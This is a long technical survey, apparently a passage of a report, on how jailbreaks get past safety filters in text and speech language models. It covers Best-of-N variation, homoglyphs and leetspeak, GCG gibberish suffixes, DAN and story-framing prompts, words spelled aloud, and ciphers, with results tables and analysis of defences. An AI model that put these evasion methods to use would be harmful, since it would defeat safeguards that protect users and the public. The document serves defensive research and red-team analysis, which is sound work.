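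- **Capitals:** they gave each letter a 60% chance of random capitalisation.
- **Noise:** they gave each character a 6% chance of moving one place up or down in the character code, which can turn "garden" into "harden".

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 variations of each. At least one variation worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests worked when sent once without changes.

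Capitals have no sound, and scrambled words are hard to pronounce, so for audio Hughes and colleagues varied the sound instead. They recorded people reading the requests, changed the speed, pitch and volume, and added background speech, noise and music. With up to 7,200 variations per request, the attack success rates, again counted by request, were:

| Model | Requests that worked at least once |
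|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% |
| DiVA | 87% |

These are all older end-to-end speech models, not cascaded systems. DiVA, an open-source model, uses Whisper's encoder but passes the encoded sound to its language model without a transcript. Hughes and colleagues also turned off Google's optional safety filter for Gemini. Their audio results are therefore no evidence about spelling, and little evidence about what would happen if a filter checked a transcript first.

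A cascaded system would probably weaken this attack, because the attack depends on variety. In separate tests, single changes to the sound raised success by only about 5 percentage points at most. When the researchers replayed recordings that had worked, the models gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average. Success came from trying many combinations, and it grew with the number of attempts according to a power law:

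−log(R) = a × N^(−b)

Here R is the share of requests that have worked after N variations, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. As N grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and R approaches 100%.

A recogniser would turn many of those N recordings into the same transcript, since a slightly faster or higher voice still says the same words. The language model would then receive the same plain request repeatedly, and its replies would vary only through randomness. In the audio tests with 500 attempts on GPT-4o Realtime, varying the sound achieved 3 times the success rate of repeating the same recording. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it achieved 4.75 times the rate. A cascade might remove much of that advantage, but it would not remove all of it, because heavy distortion causes transcription errors, and each new error gives the model and the filter a slightly different text.

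### Repairing typed text

Typed disguises don't pass through a voice, so a text filter needs other ways to recover the ordinary word. The main repairs each deal with some disguises and miss others:

| Repair | Example it can fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | 𝔤arden | Cyrillic lookalikes, invisible characters, leetspeak and misspellings |
| Lookalike table | gаrden | Characters not in the table, and misspellings |
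| Removal of invisible characters | garden with a zero-width character inside | Every visible disguise |
| Spell-checker | gadren | Errors that form another word, such as "harden" |
| Rendering and character recognition | gаrden | Misspellings, and most leetspeak |

Unicode normalisation gives a single form to characters that can be encoded in several ways. For example, "Å" can be one character, or an "A" followed by a separate ring. The stronger versions, NFKC and NFKD, also replace stylised letters such as "𝔤" with plain ones. They leave a Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a different letter from the Latin one. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that normalisation cannot give such lookalikes the same code.

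A lookalike table fills this gap by listing replacements. Unicode publishes two, a broad one for detecting security problems and one of characters that often look identical in typefaces with a harmonised design. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, applies its own table, then normalises the text, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and tidies the spaces. This cleaning worked well when the detector was in use but not on its training text, where it removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from.

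No table of lookalike characters is likely to be complete. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many lookalikes but fail on others, including a version of "7" that people can read easily. The dangerous lookalikes are those that the table omits but the model can still read, since a jailbreak needs the model to understand the request. A table can also corrupt legitimate text, for instance by replacing Cyrillic letters in a Russian word with Latin ones.

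Invisible characters are easy to delete, but emoji depend on some of them, so *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends targeting the particular patterns that hidden messages use. A filter could instead delete all invisible characters from its own copy of the text and leave the user's text intact. The model would then receive characters that the filter had not checked, which is a risk if they contain instructions.

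Spell-checking has a mixed record. Gröndahl and colleagues measured its effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. For one classifier, typing errors cut the score from 0.70 to 0.40, and a spell-checker brought it back to 0.67. For another, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.23 and recovered only to 0.43. The researchers had chosen the errors partly to resist correction. A spell-checker may also change an unusual name into an ordinary word.

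Gröndahl and colleagues expected leetspeak to be easier to undo because their version always used the same digit for the same letter. They suggested a program that turns the digits back into letters. Such a program would need to leave real numbers and order codes unchanged. With less regular versions of leetspeak, it would also need to determine whether "1" stands for "i" or "l". Training on disguised examples also raised the first classifier's score under leetspeak from 0.19 to 0.71.

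Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), researchers at Meta, combined repairs of this kind in a single tool. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, they report that it restored classifiers to their normal performance on text with altered characters while using little computation. They recommend retraining for attacks that change the wording rather than the characters.

A filter could also turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This should suit homoglyphs and invisible characters, since the software would work from roughly what a person sees. The best evidence is indirect and comes from *Pixel-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that checks whether a recording contains a typed keyword. Like the text-to-speech study, *Pixel-KWS* compares a version that receives pictures of characters with one that looks up their codes.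 It reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| Disguise of the keyword | Character codes | Pictures of characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 40.9% | 20.8% |
| Leetspeak | 36.0% | 31.7% |

These figures are for the harder test set, with every eligible character replaced. Leetspeak changed only 42% of the characters, while homoglyphs changed 67%. Even so, pictures cut the errors from homoglyphs by about half but helped much less with leetspeak, because a "4" still looks like a "4" in a picture. Character-recognition software would presumably return "g4rd3n" unchanged, so the filter would still need a way to turn the digits back into letters.

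## Machine-generated gibberish suffixes read aloud

Some jailbreaks leave the request in plain words and add a string of computer-generated gibberish after it to stop the model from refusing. This is not character-level obfuscation, because the gibberish doesn't hide the request, which a text filter can still read. The gibberish works only if the model receives almost exactly the right characters, and researchers have measured how poorly speech preserves them.

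### Why exact characters matter

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The search tries to reduce this quantity:

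loss(s) = −log P(agreeing opening | request followed by s)

Here, s is the suffix. At each step the program uses the model's internal calculations to find token replacements that might lower the loss. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The formula doesn't reward readable text, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, symbols and stray capitals. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial ones of the time. The attack success rate, counted by request, reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude.

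These suffixes are fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly altered characters in suffixes that worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Altering 10% of the characters could cut the attack success rate to below 1%. They call a suffix "k-unstable" if the attack survives fewer than k changed characters and fails at k or more.

An invented string with no effect on any model shows what speech would do to such a suffix:

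- **Typed:** water ]( flourWith gardenly !-- Two
- **Read aloud:** water flour with gardenly two
- **Possible transcript:** Water flour with garden Lee, too.

The transcript omits the brackets and dashes, splits "flourWith" into two ordinary words, and replaces a non-word with a name. A language model receives quite different tokens for the two strings, though a person would find them about equally meaningless.

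Robey and colleagues used this fragility to build a defence that sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. A speech recogniser's errors alter prompts in a similar way. But it produces only one transcript per recording, and its errors aren't random, so an attacker could test many suffixes and keep any that are transcribed correctly.

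### Five text jailbreaks converted to speech

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, compared typed and spoken versions of five text jailbreaks, as background to an audio attack of their own. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and used the text-to-speech software Coqui for the spoken versions. Besides GCG, they tested four attacks written in ordinary language:

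- **DeepInception** places the request inside a series of nested fictional scenes.
- **DAN** ("Do Anything Now") asks the model to play a character without rules.
- **ICA**, the in-context attack, shows the model examples of harmful questions with answers.
- **Multilingual** translates the request into another language.

The targets were one cascaded system (FunAudioLLM) and three end-to-end speech models, all of which also accept typed text. Chen and colleagues tried each prompt ten times, used a classifier to judge the replies, and counted a success if any attempt worked. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, first typed and then spoken.

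| Prompt | FunAudioLLM (cascaded) | Mini-Omni (end-to-end) | Qwen2-Audio (end-to-end) | SpeechGPT (end-to-end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10%, 24% | 2%, 18% | 2%, 4% | 40%, 16% |
| GCG | 49%, 15% | 16%, 19% | 8%, 19% | 40%, 35% |
| DeepInception | 96%, 92% | 12%, 0% | 86%, 58% | 56%, 4% |
| DAN | 98%, 98% | 18%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| ICA | 68%, 96% | 18%, 0% | 14%, 0% | 70%, 0% |
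| Multilingual | 100%, 82% | 2%, 0% | 100%, 2% | 0%, 0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the five attacks averaged 42.7% on text models and 9.1% on end-to-end speech models. The 42.7% matches the typed results for the same three end-to-end models. On those three models, the whole drop came from the four attacks in ordinary language, which fell from 48% typed to 5% spoken. GCG averaged 21% typed and 24% spoken, so the drop is not evidence that speech destroys gibberish.

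The cascaded system shows the opposite pattern. The four attacks in ordinary language worked about as well spoken as typed, averaging about 92% and 91%, while GCG's success rate fell from 49% typed to 15% spoken. A plain spoken request succeeded 24% of the time, so adding the spoken suffix didn't help and may have lowered the success rate. This is the clearest evidence that transcription breaks a jailbreak that depends on exact characters.

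The experiment was small, with one cascaded system and one piece of voice software. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so the gap between 24% and 15% is only four or five requests. Several GCG figures are odd percentages, which are impossible with 50 requests, so the number of GCG prompts was probably different.

On the cascaded system, however, plain requests worked more often when spoken than when typed (24% against 10%). Chen and colleagues suggest that errors from the voice software and the recogniser interfere with the language model's refusals. If so, the same transcription errors that ruin a suffix can also make a model slightly more willing to answer the request.

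### What the recogniser does to a suffix

Chen and colleagues examined the suffixes to explain why GCG failed on the cascaded system. On average, 7% of the symbols were punctuation, which text-to-speech software usually can't voice. Coqui could pronounce the invented words, but a speech recogniser then replaced many of them. Whisper's transcripts of the spoken suffixes had an average word error rate of 49%.

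Losses on this scale would break most of the suffixes that Robey and colleagues studied. Suppose a 100-character suffix stops working once 10 characters change. If each lost symbol counts as a change, the missing punctuation accounts for 7, and a single misheard word could easily account for the other 3. Word error rate is only a rough guide to how many characters change, since transcribing "gardenly" as "garden Lee" counts as two errors even though most of the letters are right.

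*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later reported even larger losses with different software. Word error rates often exceeded 75% for GCG and a variant of it, but stayed below 5% for two kinds of jailbreak written in fluent language.

Neither measurement separates the effect of the lost punctuation from that of the lost words. A researcher could separate them by restoring only the punctuation or only the invented words in a suffix's transcript, typing each version into the language model, and checking which one makes the attack work again. The answer would matter for recognisers that add their own punctuation. They might put a comma or full stop where the suffix had a bracket, but they would be unlikely to restore the bracket.

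The results for end-to-end models are harder to explain. Spoken GCG beat the plain spoken request by 15 percentage points on Qwen2-Audio and 19 on SpeechGPT. Chen and colleagues point out that these models don't transcribe, so they can receive the sound of an invented word without a recogniser replacing it. But the audio also lacks the punctuation, and Chen and colleagues designed the suffixes for the text models underlying the speech models.

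The extra sound may have helped by itself. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) informally describes failed experiments, some of which combined typed jailbreaks with meaningless noise. The noise made Qwen2-Audio easier to jailbreak, and longer noise worked better, but neither noise nor silence had any effect on Gemini. Testing whether a spoken suffix does more than add sound would require a control in which the request is followed by unrelated speech as long as the suffix.

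Speech is also a weaker barrier when the suffix consists of real words. GCG doesn't optimise for readability, but BEAST, another search method, restricts its search to fluent text. *AdvWave* (2024), another study of attacks on speech models, converted suffixes from both methods to speech. Because the recogniser favours standard spelling, it would tend to preserve a suffix made of ordinary words.

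### Recordings that are too long

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of the other four attacks on end-to-end models to the length of the recordings. Speech takes up far more of a model's input than text does. In their measurements, the same content needed roughly eight to ten times as many tokens as audio:

| Attack | Average recording | Tokens as audio | Tokens as text |
|---|---|---|---|
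| DeepInception | 41 seconds | 1,175 | 118 |
| DAN | 56 seconds | 1,688 | 194 |
| ICA | 57 seconds | 1,567 | 193 |
| Multilingual | 136 seconds | 4,082 | 497 |

Some end-to-end models have a fixed limit on how much audio they can take in. Whisper's encoder, which several of them use, accepts 30 seconds at a time, and SpeechGPT's limit was 512 tokens. All four attacks exceeded both limits. If the actual request comes at the end, the model may never receive it. In one ICA test, Qwen2-Audio answered the example question at the start of the recording but not the one the attacker wanted answered.

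A cascaded system can avoid this problem by transcribing a long recording in sections. The language model then receives a few hundred text tokens, well within its capacity. GCG prompts probably didn't have this problem on the end-to-end models either, because a request with a short suffix takes much less time to say than a story or a set of examples.

Length doesn't explain every result. DeepInception recordings averaged 41 seconds, over the 30-second limit, yet the attack worked for 58% of requests on Qwen2-Audio, perhaps because enough of the prompt came before the cut. On Mini-Omni, the typed versions of these four attacks worked for at most 18% of requests, so their success rates had less room to fall.

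This kind of attack works better spoken than typed on some later models. Yu and colleagues compared a typed attack in the style of DeepInception with a spoken version delivered in a chosen tone. On GPT-4o Realtime, the attack success rate on AdvBench requests rose from 44% typed to 58% spoken. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 86% to 89%, but on Qwen2.5-Omni it fell. The near-total failure that Chen and colleagues found was therefore specific to the models and recordings they used. Tone may account for some of the difference between the typed and spoken results, because the typed version had none.

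### GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

An earlier study, *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also found that text jailbreaks did badly in ChatGPT's voice mode, for reasons that had little to do with spelling. The researchers played synthetic speech from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone running the ChatGPT app. They used 30 forbidden questions, five in each of six categories, and judged the replies by hand.

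They tried the questions in three forms: alone, with each of five well-known text jailbreaks, and as the end of a short fictional story. The attack success rates here count attempts:

| Spoken prompt | Attempts that worked | Average length of the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 23.3% | no jailbreak |
| Question with a text jailbreak | 3.3% | 422 words, 171 seconds |
| Question as part of a story | 77.8% | 25 words, 8 seconds |

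The text jailbreaks were less successful than asking the question directly. They were written in ordinary English, so the loss of odd characters can't be the main reason. One explanation Shen and colleagues offer is that GPT-4o sometimes treated a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn. In one test it began to reply after "Let's play a game" and missed the question that followed. Longer recordings contain more pauses, so this has more chances to happen.

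GPT-4o also seemed to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. It refused most of them even when Shen and colleagues replaced the forbidden question with "What is the result of 1 + 1?" The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreak prompts. That would be evidence that the wording, unlike a GCG suffix, came through the voice mode well enough to be recognised.

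Length therefore can't account for the whole difference between 3.3% and 77.8%. The stories were much shorter, but they were also new to OpenAI, simpler in wording and split across two turns of conversation. Shen and colleagues tested some of these differences separately, using one of their three stories:

| Version of the story prompt | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|
| Complete story, in two turns | 73.3% |
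| Complete story, in one turn | 60.0% |
| Request as a statement, with no story around it | 30.0% |

All of these prompts were short, so the story itself clearly made a difference. Splitting it across two turns may also have helped, although 73.3% and 60.0% are only 22 and 18 of 30 attempts. The tests did not include a long version of the story or a short version of a text jailbreak, either of which would have shown more directly how much length matters.

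Comparing figures across these studies is risky for the same reason. Chen and colleagues gave each prompt ten chances, while Shen and colleagues counted individual attempts on a live product with its own safeguards. Feng and colleagues, who tested several attacks on the same set of models, consider the settings of earlier studies too different to compare directly. A low attack success rate for a spoken prompt is evidence about spelling only if the typed version works, the whole recording reaches the model, and the transcript shows which characters changed. Of the results here, only GCG on FunAudioLLM comes close to meeting all three conditions.

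## Words spelled aloud letter by letter

Letters are easy to say aloud, unlike the brackets and dashes in a gibberish suffix. A speaker can disguise a word by spelling it, as in "g, a, r, d, e, n", and leave the listener to join the letters. This gets past a text filter only if the transcript keeps the letters apart, and speech recognisers can write a spelled word in several ways.

### Three transcripts of the same letters

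| Transcript | What the filter receives | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| g a r d e n | Six separate letters | A keyword match fails, though a filter trained on spaced-out words may recognise it |
| G-A-R-D-E-N | Six letters with hyphens between them | A keyword match fails, but a simple rule can rejoin the letters |
| garden | The ordinary word | The disguise is gone |

Hyphens help a filter because they mark where a spelled-out word starts and ends. With spaces alone, a program that joins every run of single letters would turn "plant a g a r d e n" into "plant agarden". The program could try several ways of dividing the run, or a language model could pick the reading that makes sense. SingGuard-NSFA, the guard model for AI agents, treats spaced-out letters as a risk category.

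A speech recogniser's bias toward standard spelling protects less against words spelled aloud than against leetspeak. "G4rd3n" and "garden" sound the same, so the recogniser writes the more common spelling. The names of the six letters sound nothing like "garden", so the audio can outweigh this bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recording fits "g a r d e n" a million times better than it fits "garden", and that "garden" is a thousand times as common as "g a r d e n" in the training transcripts. The separate letters are still a thousand times as probable. The recogniser will write "garden" only if its training transcripts often gave the whole word where a speaker had spelled it, or if a later step such as inverse text normalisation joins the letters.

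Nobody appears to have published a count of how often recognisers write a spelled-out word as separate letters and how often as one word. Human transcribers follow conventions that vary with what the speaker is spelling. The transcribers for *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) kept acronyms such as "NASA" and "USA" in their usual written form, but wrote out numbers, email addresses and web addresses as spoken. A recogniser trained on such transcripts would probably write "USA" as one unit. This is weak evidence for how it would write "garden" spelled aloud, because people rarely spell that word unless someone has misheard it.

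The closest evidence comes from *EVI* (Spithourakis, Vulić and colleagues, 2022), which collected 5,506 conversations in English, Polish and French from a telephone system that asked callers for their postcode, name and date of birth. Google's recogniser transcribed the calls. Before the researchers' software could look anything up, it had to convert spelled letters in the transcripts into a standard form, for example by reducing "Bravo", or "B for" followed by a word starting with B, to "B". Google's recogniser evidently did not always do this itself, so a filter reading its raw transcripts would sometimes have received a spelled item in pieces rather than whole.

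The same recordings suggest that recognisers are less accurate on letters than on digits. British postcodes mix the two, while Polish and French ones contain only digits. With the stricter of two methods for extracting the answer, the system got 55% of British postcodes exactly right, compared with 92% of Polish and 72% of French ones. The languages, callers and postcode formats also differ, so letters may not explain the whole gap.

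Google's recogniser also returned a list of alternative transcripts, nearly five per English recording on average, and Spithourakis and colleagues searched the whole list for a usable answer. This is sensible for a postcode, but in a voice assistant it could let a spelled-out word past a filter that checks only the top transcript, if the application then acts on a lower one in which the letters form a word.

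A recogniser may also write the letter names by sound. *LASER* (2025), a set of rules for scoring transcripts with a language model, accepts "aytiem" and "ayteeyam" as spellings of "ATM". Similarly, a recogniser could write "garden", spelled aloud, as something like "gee ay are dee ee en". A score that accepts these forms is reasonable for judging whether the recogniser heard correctly, but it would hide spelling differences that matter to a filter. Mansoor and colleagues avoid this by counting formatting errors separately from misheard words.

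### Why voice products have to accept spelling

A voice product can't block every spelled word, because honest callers regularly spell things. A company needs the exact letters of a surname, an email address or a booking code, and it often has no other way to get them over the phone.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measured how well voice agents do this. In each of 200 tasks, an agent called a simulated customer to fill in missing database fields, usually just one. The customer spelled accurately on request and corrected mistakes. Ray and Barres tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice Think Fast, and GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning settings. They counted an answer as right only if every character matched.

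An agent that communicated by text completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents completed between 14% and 41% of them under all three test conditions, which were an ordinary call, a noisy one and one with interruptions. Results depended heavily on what the customer was supplying:

| Item | Right under all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
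| Street addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
| Medicines | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow fixed patterns, so an agent can rule out many wrong answers. Invented names and medicines offer far fewer clues, and agents did worst on them even though the customer would spell them when asked.

In these tests, agents chose when to ask for a spelling. When Ray and Barres told them to follow a fixed procedure of spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming, success on ordinary calls rose by 15 to 37 percentage points, though each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The higher success rate gives developers a good commercial reason to make their agents ask for spellings and join the letters correctly, and the same skill would help an agent reconstruct a disguised word.

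Spelling did not reliably repair an error. Agents first recorded 347 answers wrongly. They ended up with the right answer in 10% of cases when they did nothing further, 24% when they only asked for a spelling, 26% when they only read the answer back, and 35% when they did both. The agents chose which answers to check, so these figures don't prove that checking caused the improvement. *τ-Voice* (2026), an earlier test of voice agents on longer customer-service tasks, also found that agents failed to transcribe names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then could not verify the caller or continue with the task.

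A jailbreak needs much less accuracy than a booking system. If the transcript contains "g a r t e n", an airline would record the wrong surname, but a language model given a question about watering plants could still infer "garden". A high error rate on exact names is therefore weak evidence that spelled jailbreaks would fail. Transcription errors may even help them, because a filter that rejoins the letters and searches for "garden" would miss "garten".

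In experiments with synthetic speech, the text-to-speech software can also drop letters when it generates the recording. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that Kokoro, one such program, repeatedly dropped the "A" when spelling out the code "MEAL" and left the "K" out of the flight number "SK915" three times in a row.

### Reading a word aloud works almost as well as spelling it

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, tested spelled words as a jailbreak on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio directly. They took 50 harmful questions from AdvBench and had GPT-4 Turbo simplify each one to contain a single harmful word. They removed that word from the typed question and supplied it in a recording. Typed instructions told the model to identify the word, put it back and answer.

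Google's text-to-speech software either read the word normally or spelled it. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also typed the separate letters into the instructions and, in another test, typed the plain question without instructions. They tried each question five times, repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results. They used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, to judge the answers.

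| How Gemini received the harmful word | Questions that worked at least once in five attempts | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in the plain question | 0% | 0% |
| Typed as separate letters | 27.33% | 10.53% |
| Read aloud | 62.67% | 35.87% |
| Spelled aloud | 70.67% | 43.20% |

Most of the effect came from speaking the word instead of typing it. The success rate for separate letters was 43 percentage points higher when they were spoken than when they were typed. Spelling the word aloud instead of saying it as a whole word added only 8 points, or 4 questions out of 50. A difference that small might shrink or disappear with different questions.

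Yang and colleagues say the attack makes both the text and the audio look harmless to Gemini's safeguards, which screen for explicitly harmful content. That fits the version that spelled the harmful word aloud, but the version that spoke the word normally worked nearly as well, so hiding the word by spelling it can't have been the main reason the attack succeeded.

In another part of the study, Yang and colleagues had software read 350 complete harmful questions aloud to the same model, and only 1.81% succeeded in five attempts. The comparison is loose because these were different questions, asked without the jailbreak instructions. Still, the result suggests that Gemini could recognise a harmful question in speech, and that its safeguards failed when part of the question was typed and part was spoken.

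The experiment did not include a test with the complete harmful word typed into the same jailbreak instructions, so the 27.33% for typed letters could reflect the separated letters, the instructions or both. Besides explaining the missing word, the instructions included wording from an earlier jailbreak designed to make the model comply.

The two measures of success also show that some questions were much easier than others. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

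1 − (1 − p)⁵

With p at 43.2%, this gives 94%, well above the 70.67% that Yang and colleagues measured. On average, about 15 of the 50 questions never worked in a run, and the rest worked in roughly three attempts out of five. Repeating a failed question would therefore help less than the average success rate implies.

The experiment provides limited evidence about transcription for two reasons. Yang and colleagues supplied typed instructions with the audio, so a caller on a voice-only line could not have made the same attack. They also didn't place a separate recogniser in front of the model, so there was no transcript for a filter to read. A separate test with Whisper includes spelled words.

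In a cascaded system, a caller would have to speak the instructions too, and the language model would receive everything as text. If the transcript kept the letters apart, the model's input would look most like the typed-letter version, which worked for 27.33% of questions rather than 70.67%. If the caller read the word aloud, it would appear in plain form next to the rest of the question, and the filter could check them together. An app that accepts typing and speech in the same conversation would get this benefit only if its filter combined the typed text with the transcript before checking either.

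### Twelve models, and why poor hearing can look like safety

Peng and colleagues ran the same attack on twelve speech models for the final version of JALMBench (2026). They used 246 harmful requests, removed one word from each, and had Google's software spell it aloud. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the answer at least 4 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

The table compares these results with the success rate when software read the whole request aloud without any jailbreak. The last column gives each model's score on 455 spoken, four-option multiple-choice questions about common knowledge.

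| Model | Whole request read aloud | One word spelled aloud | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| Spirit LM | 27.2% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| DiVA | 7.7% | 21.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 34.6% | 88.6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 41.9% | 27.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0% | 60.6% | 30.8% |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5% | 64.6% | 29.9% |
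| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 81.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 93.9% | 87.0% |
| Average | 22.1% | 45.4% | 40.3% |

Peng and colleagues also report 19.5% for GLM-4-Voice on whole requests, but both figures are far above its 2.0% for spelled words. JALMBench has no version in which the missing word was read aloud normally, so its results can't separate the effect of spelling from the effect of splitting the request between text and audio. In the Gemini 1.5 Pro experiment, splitting had a much larger effect than spelling.

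SpeechGPT and Spirit LM appear very safe against spelled words, but they also did badly on the quiz. A model that can't work out which word the letters form has nothing harmful to answer. If a harmful answer requires the model to recover the word, its success rate has two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(word recovered) × P(harmful answer | word recovered)

One hypothetical model recovers the spelled word in 5% of cases and gives a harmful answer in 60% of those, so the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Another recovers the word in 95% of cases and gives a harmful answer in 10% of those, so the attack succeeds 9.5% of the time. The first model looks safer only because it rarely recovers the word. If an update let it do so as often as the second, the attack would succeed about 57% of the time.

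Spirit LM's other results support this explanation. It answered 56.1% of the harmful requests when they were typed and 27.2% when software read them aloud, and Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to its poor performance with audio. Yang and colleagues found a related problem with typed questions, where the smaller version of SALMONN gave harmful answers to 33%, against 68% for Vicuna, the language model it was built on. SALMONN's rate was lower because it gave many irrelevant answers, which the judge did not count as harmful, not because it had become more careful.

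Quiz scores are only a rough guide to whether a model can join spelled letters. SALMONN got 2.6% of the quiz right, yet the spelled-word attack succeeded on it for 81.3% of requests, so SALMONN must have recovered most of the words. Random guessing would score about 25% on the quiz, so SALMONN probably didn't choose an option in most of its answers. GLM-4-Voice had a fair quiz score, but almost no attacks on it succeeded. It may have trouble with letter names, or with combining typed instructions and audio.

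GLM-4-Voice, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM convert speech into a fixed set of sound codes before the language model processes it, while the other open models in the table use continuous measurements of the sound. Peng and colleagues suggest that sound codes may preserve more of a language model's text-based safety training. The low success rates for spelled words could equally mean that the codes make letters with similar names, such as "d" and "t", hard to tell apart.

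A harmless test could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could spell "garden" aloud, use the same typed format to ask how often to water the missing word, and record how often each model identifies it. They could then compare refusals only among models that identify the word reliably. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash already allow a rough comparison because both scored close to 90% on the quiz. The attack worked for 34.6% of requests on one and 93.9% on the other, and trouble processing the audio is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

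The benchmark also tested filters on the models' answers. Some column headings in its table of defences appear to be in the wrong order. The column labelled as the spelled-word attack averages 88.9% without a defence, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to Best-of-N Jailbreaking, and spelled words average 45.4%. With the headings corrected, Llama Guard reduced the average success rate for spelled words from 45.4% to 11.2%, while Microsoft's Azure filter reduced it only to 38.2%. Checking the answer makes sense against this trick because a model that has worked out the word will normally write it in standard spelling.

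Peng and colleagues did not filter transcripts of the requests. They had tried ordinary speech recognition, but some of the other attacks distorted the audio too much for accurate transcription. The spelled words had no added distortion, so it would have been practical to test a filter on transcripts of them.

### Letter names are easier than phoneme names

A speaker can also break a word into phonemes, its individual sounds, instead of letters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* while testing whether commercial speech models would read out harmful sentences. Their tool, HarmGen, removed a word from a typed sentence and supplied it as audio. The audio contained either a normal reading of the word or its letter names or phonemes, separated by 50 milliseconds of silence.

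The models were worse at turning phonemes back into words. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because words with different spellings can sound the same, and partly because the models' training included fewer words broken into phonemes. Spelling was usually the most effective of the three audio methods. That ranking depends mainly on how often the models refused, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they recognised the words.

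The researchers made the phoneme method work by typing a list of candidate words for the model to choose from. They report that the method still worked when the list contained only the correct word. In that case the model didn't need to recognise anything, and the typed text contained the word in standard spelling, which a filter could read.

These findings come from very few models. Of the five commercial systems in the study, two could not accept audio and Gemini 2.5 Live could not interpret the task in any of its three audio forms, which left GPT-4o-mini-audio and Qwen-omni-turbo. Gemini failed even when the word was read normally, so its failure is not evidence of a particular difficulty with spelled-out letters.

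Spelling words aloud letter by letter also requires a writing system that uses letters. Chinese characters are not made of letters, so the researchers left the method out of their Chinese tests. They left out phonemes as well, because those would have required pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. A speaker could presumably spell the pinyin aloud, but many characters share the same pinyin, so the listener would still have to work out the intended word from context.

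## Ciphers, number codes and phonetic alphabets

Spelling "garden" aloud gives the listener its letters in order. A cipher or code replaces those letters with other symbols, so a language model has to decode the symbols as well as join them. A speech recogniser usually garbles ciphertext, the disguised form of a message, when someone pronounces it as if it were words. But a code such as "golf, alfa, romeo" should survive transcription because its symbols are already dictionary words.

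### Why ciphers work on typed text

Like leetspeak, a cipher works if the model can decode it, the filter can't, and the model's safety training doesn't cover it. In 2023, early studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues used well-known encodings such as Base64. Yuan and colleagues also found that models at the time could not decode ciphers invented by users.

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unusual and invented ciphers on newer models. They encoded 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and added a sentence to each that encouraged the model to comply. Each cell below gives the share of requests that the model decoded in full, then the attack success rate, counted by request.

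| Disguise | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the same nudge | –, 0% | –, 8% |
| Base64 | 100%, 10% | 86%, 46% |
| ROT-13 (each letter moves 13 places) | 98%, 24% | 0%, 2% |
| Each letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard | 6%, 16% | 0%, 2% |
| Letters replaced by grid coordinates | 42%, 36% | 0%, 10% |
| Letters reversed within each word | 94%, 40% | 8%, 66% |
| Whole words swapped, with the key supplied | 98%, 40% | 92%, 66% |

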